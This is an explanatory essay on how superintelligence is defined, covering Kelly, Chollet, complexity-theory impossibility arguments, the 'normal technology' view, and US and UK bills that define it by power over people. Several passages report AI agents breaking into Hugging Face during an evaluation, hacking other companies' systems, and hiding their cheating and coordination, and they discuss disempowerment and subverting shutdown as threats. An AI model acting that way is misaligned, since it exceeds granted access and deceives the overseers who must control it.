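In an essay for the online magazine Backchannel, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. This is impossible because zoologists measure many kinds of thinking separately and have no single measure that covers them all. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it does badly at most other things. Kelly expects AI systems to have similar mixes of strengths and weaknesses, making them "extra-human" rather than superhuman. He compares them to physical machines, which as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, although two hundred years after the industrial revolution no single machine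 beats an average person at everything.

The best reply is *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. It accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions, and gives the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and hard. These are separate skills, yet every professional centre fielder is vastly better at the job than the post's author, because they are all ahead in every skill. In the same way, one mind can rank above another without a single scale if it leads on every dimension. The definition of ASI by Imas and colleagues relies on the same idea. Kelly's argument shows that many pairs of minds, such as a squirrel and a person, can't be ranked, but it doesn't show that this is true of every pair.

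A reader's comment under the post makes the stronger objection that people agree on which skills a centre fielder needs but have no agreed list for intelligence. This leaves the boundary of superintelligence vague, though the vagueness would hardly matter for a system that was ahead on every list anyone proposed.

Kelly's comparison with machinery holds up less well today than the rest of his essay. His examples of AI that surpassed people were calculators and search engines, each with one strength. A single language model now has many strengths, though its abilities are still uneven, as Kelly expected. Neither his claim about the concept nor the baseball reply depends on empirical results.

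### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A definition that compares performance has another problem, which the AI researcher François Chollet set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can give a system great skill without much intelligence by writing the solution into the program or by supplying enough training data to cover nearly every situation it will face. Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

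Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. By this measure, a system could outperform everyone at every familiar task, and so come close to meeting Bostrom's definition, yet be less intelligent than a child if it needed a large enough amount of data to learn those tasks.

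Chollet holds that intelligence has meaning only relative to a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can now assess, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale. He compares human minds to human bodies, which can swim, skydive and climb Everest but would be useless in most of the universe. People do well at shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, for example, but are helpless in four. He sees no reason, however, why human efficiency at learning should be the maximum. In his account, "superintelligence" can still mean faster learning or learning over a wider range.

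*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet would probably not object, since he offers his definition as useful, not as the only true one. A practical objection is that if a system can design drugs or break into computers better than anyone, the effects are the same however much data it needed. Learning efficiency matters most where no data exist yet, which presumably includes a good deal of science.

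In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep-learning systems, which include today's language models, could handle only new examples of familiar tasks. He introduced ARC along with his definition of intelligence. ARC is a set of puzzles meant to require only knowledge that people are born with, such as the fact that objects persist. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark, verified that Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 97.5% on the original version. The result weakens Chollet's description of deep learning but does not contradict his definition, because the model had read far more than any person could before it saw the puzzles.

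### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, adopt Chollet's emphasis on learning but object to using people as the standard. They direct their argument at AGI and do not discuss superintelligence by name, but it is relevant to both because the usual definitions of both refer to human ability.

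Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is not good at chess by any objective measure, because a programmer can now fairly easily write a program that plays far better. He is good only by the standards of humans, who are bad at chess. Evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier than walking for computers. If people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots, "human level" is not a natural point on any scale.

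Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that the argument wrongly equates general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, because Hassabis is describing an idealised brain rather than the actual one his critics describe.

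They propose that the field aim instead for an intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, since there are too many possible skills to test them all. They also point out that systems that learn by playing against themselves can pass human performance without imitating it, so human baselines may be a poor guide for developers.

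The new definition still uses people as a standard. A system that met it would, after some time to adapt, be better than people at every human task, which is close to Bostrom's superintelligence with a delay. The definition also does not specify what "useful" means, so someone still has to choose which tasks count.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a distinctive case for specialists. They argue that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on proteins should do better on them than one that also has to fold laundry. They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet had already cautioned that this average weights all problems equally, while the problems of the actual universe are a very different mix. The point about energy is sound, but Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence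 to beat people, not specialised software. A generalist with a large data centre could lose to a protein program on proteins and still be far ahead of every biochemist. Goldfeder and colleagues also count a model that sends each query to a specialised part of itself as an example of specialisation, so by their standard a superintelligence could be a collection of specialists.

### A convention mistaken for a sequence

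The three categories of AI are a sorting scheme, and people are mistaken when they treat them as stages that the technology must pass through in order. The Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages also began as a way of sorting objects in a museum, and much of sub-Saharan Africa went from stone to iron without a bronze age. Kelly compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, in which fish lead up to reptiles, mammals and finally humans, although every living species has been evolving for the same three billion years.

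The sequence from AGI to ASI goes wrong when a system's abilities are uneven. Suppose a test covers ten abilities, a typical person scores 50 on each, and the best person scores 100. An AI counts as an AGI if it scores at least 50 on eight or more of them. A system that scores 150 on seven abilities and 20 on the other three does not qualify. If its developers raise one of the weak scores to 50, it becomes an AGI, but it is already far above the best person at seven abilities. To make it an ASI, they would then have to improve its three weakest abilities. The system was never at roughly human level, and anyone who had planned on a long interval between AGI and ASI might get a short one.

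The scheme does get the order of the last two categories right. Any system that is far better than people at virtually all tasks also does most of them at least as well as a typical person, so every ASI would count as an AGI. This follows from the definitions and gives no reason to expect a system meeting the standard for AGI to later meet the standard for ASI.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presents a formal version of this complaint. It treats AGI as a relation between a system, a distribution of tasks, an evaluation method and a resource budget, and concludes that a claim to have reached AGI is undefined until all of these are specified. Small changes to the tasks can change whether a system qualifies. In the example above, adding two abilities at which the system fails would give it eight out of twelve, and it might no longer count as an AGI even though the system itself had not changed.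 The same objection applies to ASI, although a system with a large enough lead on enough tasks would still qualify after most changes to the list.

The paper also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. This doesn't rule out certifying it in particular cases. Turing showed that no procedure can determine for every program whether it runs forever, yet programmers know that many of their programs stop. Similarly, with a finite list of tasks and a fixed budget, testers can run the system and see whether it completes the tasks.

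### Problems that stay hard

Even a well-defined superintelligence would face problems on which extra intelligence helps very little. One example is predicting the result of a simple rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The rule contains no randomness, but a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so anyone who knows the starting number to within a millionth can predict about 20 steps. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more.

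The weather is chaotic in the same sense, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found in the early 1960s with a simplified computer model. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. A superintelligence could build better instruments and get closer to that limit, but it could not work out unmeasured decimal places by reasoning alone.

Chaos limits people as much as machines, so a system could be unable to forecast next month's weather and still be far better than people at everything else. Many goals also don't require long forecasts. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather, because it keeps correcting the temperature. So the argument rules out certain feats that people imagine for a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the category is mistaken.

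Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs, has produced a much bolder claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that nobody could supply them. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program of limited length that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours would be human-like in a given situation, she only has to do modestly better than 1%.

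The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that deciding which of the two holds is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could feed it the labelled examples and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If one of them beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, almost certainly none would. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so it can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are "decoys" and that claims about the inevitability of AGI are false.

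Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located an error in the step from Dr Ingenia's task to Perfect-vs-Chance. The informal argument is about data on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. But the proof needs a method that can learn from any source of examples, including contrived ones such as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Guerzhoy observes that replacing "human-like behaviour" with "the correct label for a photograph in ImageNet" would make the same proof show that no program can learn to label the photographs, which programs learned to do in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

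Learning methods succeed because their built-in assumptions suit particular kinds of data, and a result about the worst possible data cannot show that human data are that bad. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like".

That objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Language models add some evidence, since they are trained largely to predict what people wrote and do this much better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations, but a page of ordinary prose is not trivially simple. The theorem is also about behaving like people. A chess engine that plays moves no person would consider fails Dr Ingenia's test because it is too good, so a superintelligence could exist even if the theorem were true.

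Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for impossibility on different grounds. Computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and in their view nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its surroundings. They emphasise that such systems are not ergodic, which means that an average over many cases can be a bad guide to what happens to one case over time. Their example, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in each round. The average gain is 5% per round, so players who start with $100 have about $13,150 on average after 100 rounds. But a player who wins half the rounds ends with about 52 cents. The average is high because a few players win enormous sums, while most lose almost everything.

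Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machine learning guarantees good results only if future data come from the same distribution as the training data, and that human life never stops producing new situations. Both points are true, but a method can work without a guarantee. People also manage to learn from a past that differs from the future. The gamble is easy to model, and anyone who does the arithmetic will decline it, though Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are harder to model. Their strongest argument is against copying a brain, which would require measuring the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, but a superintelligence would not have to be a copy of a brain.

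Landgrebe and Smith also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence, partly because OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers models' scores. The audit also found that models could reproduce some answers they had apparently seen in training, which better supports Landgrebe and Smith's case. Results from 2025 and 2026 count more against their theory than against Kelly, because each open-ended task that a model learns to do reliably leaves less for the theory to rule out.

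### Capability and power

Kelly has a separate argument that would hold even if a superintelligence existed. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He writes that no amount of thought about existing data will reveal how cells age, because researchers need experiments, and these can't run faster than the processes in the cells. Genewein and colleagues accept much the same limit. But Kelly goes too far in suggesting that thinking about existing data achieves little by itself. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it now predicts others without a new experiment for each.

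In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case that the category directs attention to the wrong thing. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

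Their prediction relies on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation) and the adoption of that tool by many law firms (diffusion). Each stage has its own delays, and a better model does not remove the delays in the later stages. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

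The deeper disagreement is about whether greater capability brings greater power. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, people who worry about superintelligence assume that a more capable system is, or inevitably becomes, a more powerful one, so they concentrate on not losing control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this. A model might be able to run a company better than its chief executive, but it has no power over the company until someone gives it that power. On this view, safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, and less on how far the model surpasses people.

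Critics doubt that the delays will last. The same commentary argues that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will push AI past the obstacles to adoption. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines took over that as well. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual impact does not imply continuity with past technologies. Its author concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks the important question is how far AI will change what it means to be human.

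Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025. In June 2026 their newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Part of this dispute is about wording, because a technology can be transformative enough to satisfy the critics and still be normal in the sense that electricity is.

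The claim about power is empirical, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face weakens the idea that capability leads to power only through deployment. Nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to the platform, so their capabilities gave them some power that no human had decided to grant. But people had set up the evaluation and failed to contain the agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call that a failure of the institutions on which they say safety depends.

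## The view that superintelligence is defined by power over people

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Some legislators and campaigners instead include power in the definition of superintelligence, so a system qualifies if people or their governments could no longer control or overrule it. Comparison with human ability is one of several conditions in these definitions, and one draft law omits it.

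### Why lawmakers start from control

People who want to prevent something have a reason to define it by the harm it could do. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made the fullest case of this kind in September 2026, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. In a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the heads of the AI companies make their technology more advanced when they admit that they do not fully understand it and that it is escaping their control. Casar wants Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control".

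As evidence, Sanders and Casar cite incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI systems hacked into other companies' computers, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. They also quote earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too advanced for the companies to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. They say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its word.

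None of the systems in these incidents was a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which helps the case for a definition based on control. If people can lose control of AI while its abilities are still uneven, a ban that applied only to generally superior systems would come too late. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a loss of control would be catastrophic, since none came close to displacing a government.

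Some people who build these systems agree with Sanders and Casar. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

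### Three characteristics together

An earlier American bill treats the loss of control as only one part of the definition. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

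- It can enable a device or software to work well by itself for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can enable a device or software to potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight and that pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

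The standard of ability is low. A system that only matched people across most domains would meet it, and most writers would call that system an AGI. The self-modification condition is also loose, because "potentially" and "plausibly" together require little more than a possibility. The definition is narrow mainly because a system must meet all the conditions at once. Even that is less strict than it seems, since "easily be modified" could cover a chatbot that a programmer can make run by itself for days using a short script.

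This looseness matters less in S. 2938 than it would in a ban on superintelligence, because a company could tell whether the bill applied to it by adding up the computing used to train its system, without anyone deciding what counts as superintelligence. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme, and every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether such systems could become superintelligent, and would propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation.

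### Either ability or power

Sanders and Casar join their conditions with "or", so a system would need to meet only one of them. Their descriptions of the bill changed within three weeks. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave one wording, and the press release of 3 September gave another. They used a third when they unveiled the bill on 23 September, and the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints it.

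| Text | Ability that is enough for a ban | Power that is enough for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, early September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
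| Announcement, 23 September | Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most. The summary's wording would have banned any system about as good as a typical person at a broad range of tasks, so the ban on superintelligence would also have banned AGI. The later wording sets a higher bar and requires it in most domains. The part about power no longer includes "undermining" the government, a far weaker word than "overthrowing". A successful disinformation campaign, for example, might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

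The bill's full text was not yet public on 3 September, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, so the sponsors had room to revise it. The Associated Press received the bill before the unveiling, and its report in the Los Angeles Times describes the power condition as an ability to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". If the bill uses that wording, its definition would exclude a system that could only help people do these things.

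Because either condition is enough, the bill would ban both a perfectly obedient system that was better than people in most domains and a system of ordinary ability that could somehow disempower humanity. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would exclude both.

The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. Casar highlighted its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify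 it or disable it, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Power alone

The British bill goes furthest in defining superintelligence by power. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage British national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they carry out their functions. The bill makes no comparison with human intelligence.

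The verbs in the bill's definition vary widely in strength. Ordinary fraud software often circumvents the police, so the definition depends mainly on the requirement of serious damage to national security to stay narrow. The bill doesn't specify how serious the damage must be, or whether a system that could defeat only one of the authorities would qualify.

ControlAI adds a list of "precursor skills" that would show a system getting closer to superintelligence:

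- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- obtaining money or credit on a scale sufficient to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or armed robots

The capabilities listed in the bill correspond closely to four of the six "superpowers" in Bostrom's 2014 book: hacking, social manipulation, economic productivity and technology research. A fifth, intelligence amplification, appears elsewhere in the bill as a ban on automating AI research. Only strategizing has no counterpart. Bostrom, who defined superintelligence by ability, described these as abilities a superintelligence would have, while the bill treats them as warning signs.

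A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently. People may still be involved if their part is nominal, or if they only supply resources and access or carry out the system's directions. A system without a body would therefore have the skill of weapons development if it hired people to build a weapon it had designed.

The penalties are heavier than in the American bills. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed a superintelligence could face life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Working to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill would count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, even if the work was meant to be beneficial or was a by-product of other research.

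### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some campaigners define superintelligence by ability rather than power. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition on its development. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It includes loss of control among the dangers given as reasons for the prohibition, but not in the definition.

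The Statement's central demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not end before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, whereas the ban that Sanders and Casar propose is permanent. The findings of another Sanders bill, on data centres, quote this demand (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the Statement, which had more than 30,000 signatures within days, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece opposing it.

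An ability-based definition suits a short public appeal because nobody has to enforce it. The signatories only had to agree that a system better than everyone at nearly everything should not exist yet. A prosecutor enforcing a law would need a more specific definition.

### Four systems under five definitions

Four examples make the differences easier to see. The first is a program that proves theorems better than any mathematician but does nothing else. It runs on a sealed computer, and a person carries problems in and proofs out. The second is a program that runs on the same sealed computer but is far better than people at every cognitive task. The third is a fleet of 100,000 hacking agents, each no better than an average human hacker, that together could shut down the computer networks of a country's police and government for weeks. The fourth is a current frontier model, one of the most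 capable general-purpose models available, which can work for hours as an agent but is still unreliable at many tasks.

| System | Statement on Superintelligence | S. 2938 | Sanders and Casar, early September summary | Sanders and Casar, 23 September | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed theorem prover | No | No | No | No | Almost certainly no |
| Sealed system better at everything | Yes | Probably, if connecting it is an easy modification | Yes, by ability | Yes, by ability | Unclear |
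| Fleet of ordinary hackers | No | No, too limited in range | Probably, by undermining the government | Only if it could overthrow the government | Probably yes |
| Current frontier model | No | Arguable | Arguably yes, by ability | Probably not | No, but some further training would be a crime |

Every definition excludes the theorem prover. It is too narrow for the ability-based definitions, and it has no means of threatening anyone, so it doesn't meet the power-based ones either. A proof that broke a widely used form of encryption could do great damage, but a person would have to take the proof and decide to use it.

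In the next two rows, a system's ability and its power differ. The sealed generalist is a superintelligence under the Statement's definition and Bostrom's, and Sanders and Casar would ban it whether or not it could harm anyone. Under the British definition, the answer depends on how "can" is interpreted. A court might decide that a system with no connections can't damage national security, or it might consider what the system could do if it persuaded its operator to connect it. ControlAI lists manipulation as a precursor skill, so its drafters presumably had something like the second reading in mind.

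The fleet of 100,000 agents is the opposite case, since no one would call its members superintelligent. The UK bill would probably cover it, because the authorities would be as unable to function as if a single genius had attacked them. But the bill does not specify whether the agents are one "system" or many, and a prosecutor might have to show that the damage came from the fleet acting as a whole. The same uncertainty affects the power condition in the Sanders and Casar bill.

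Frontier models are the most disputed case, mostly because people disagree about what the models can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that AGI already exists, so they might well conclude that today's models match people across "a broad range" of tasks. The early wording of the Sanders and Casar bill would then make those models illegal. Lyons-Cunha considers all existing AI narrow, and would conclude that the same wording does not cover them.

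### Vagueness, tests and existing systems

Good evidence supports the complaint that these bills would reach existing AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. In their announcement of 23 September, the sponsors said that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Deceiving humans is one of the precursor characteristics, and Axios reported that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

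Casar had already partly answered this, saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. The sponsors also appear to want the bill to affect existing models, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from them. But removing a capability such as deception may be much harder than removing a feature from ordinary software. A model that can write a convincing villain can also write a convincing lie, and a ban on the capacity to deceive would seem to cover both abilities.

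ControlAI's bill addresses the charge of vagueness in the most detail. It counts an improvement in a precursor skill as "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. The Home Secretary could also prescribe tests and thresholds, which would count as evidence but would not be conclusive. The minister would have to justify the required precautions to Parliament, explain why they were no more restrictive than necessary, and review that assessment at least every six months.

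That is still a demanding standard for developers. They often can't predict what a training run will add to a model's abilities, and the bill presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever their work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Training a model to write better code, for example, will tend to make it better at finding flaws in other people's code. ControlAI anticipated this problem and would require developers to manage abilities that are likely to transfer to hacking and the other precursor skills. This closes a loophole but could also restrict ordinary progress in programming. A self-reporting scheme would protect developers who disclosed accidental results, provided they had taken the prescribed measures.

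There is no agreed test for superintelligence under any of the definitions, and power is even harder to test than ability. Testers can compare a model with mathematicians on a set of problems, but they can't directly test whether it could defeat an army. They have to test separate skills and estimate the model's power from the results, which is presumably why ControlAI added the precursor list. Hawley and Blumenthal propose a programme that would postpone the question by collecting evidence before Congress decides on permanent rules.

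A definition by power also depends on how strong the authorities are. If a government doubled its spending on cyber defence, a system that had counted as a superintelligence might stop counting as one without having changed. Lawmakers may not mind, because the danger would have fallen too, but this makes the definition unsuitable for measuring progress in AI. Genewein and colleagues fixed their standard at 2010 technology to avoid this kind of shift.

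Other critics accept that something should be done but think these bills go too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus, the psychologist who proposed the cooking test for AGI, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be needed. He opposes a permanent ban that applies only in the United States. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

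### Where the bills stand

None of these bills is law. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its commerce committee on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in the autumn, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities. Its sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win back the House and Senate, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

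In Britain, Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP and not part of the government's programme. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ControlAI's text also needs correcting, because the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which contains no offence, when the offence is in 13(9). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the British and American bills as parts of one movement, although their definitions would cover different systems.

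### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 22 September 2026, while Sanders and Casar were preparing to unveil their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He said that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". Common Dreams, which opposes his policy, concluded from his remarks that he did not know superintelligence already had a specific meaning among AI researchers.

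Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term would cover even a spam filter. His promise in the same speech that "we will only encourage superintelligence" could therefore simply mean that he supports the AI industry. Casar took the word in its older sense and replied that experts were warning superintelligence could kill countless people, and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Conversely, anyone who learned the word from Trump would take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on all AI.

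The change would be particularly awkward in legal drafting. Hawley and Blumenthal define artificial superintelligence as "artificial intelligence" with certain additional characteristics. Trump's instruction applies to his administration, not to bills in Congress, but if a department copied the definition into its own rules and replaced "artificial intelligence" as instructed, the rules would define artificial superintelligence as a kind of "super intelligence".

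## Whether superhuman results on separate tasks add up to general superiority

AI systems already beat humans at many tasks, but people disagree about what that implies for superintelligence. Those who see superintelligence as the upper part of a scale of ability expect the remaining gaps to close as models improve, until some system is better than humans at almost everything. Critics such as Kelly and Goldfeder expect every system to have gaps, with new ones appearing as old ones close. The British bill doesn't depend on who is right, because a system with enormous gaps could still hack or manipulate well enough to be dangerous.

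### Mathematics

The steepest recent gains are in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch introduced that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article on the technology site QbitAI.

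Somebody already knows the answer to each of these problems, so even a perfect score can't show that a model is better than all mathematicians. But the people who wrote them specialise in different areas, and probably none of them could solve most of the others' problems. A model that solves nearly all the problems has matched a group of specialists in their own areas. That falls just short of the definition by Imas and colleagues, which requires a system to exceed the best person in each ability.

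Open problems are a better test of superiority because nobody has solved them. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. In addition, they mention hundreds of manuscripts that one OpenAI model produced in a single batch, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

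These results have been checked to different degrees. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof and many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are still only candidates. When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, it warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Some problems also stay open mainly because few people work on them, so the number of results is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than how well known the problems are.

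### Unfamiliar games, long tasks and attacks on networks

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. On 3 September, the foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

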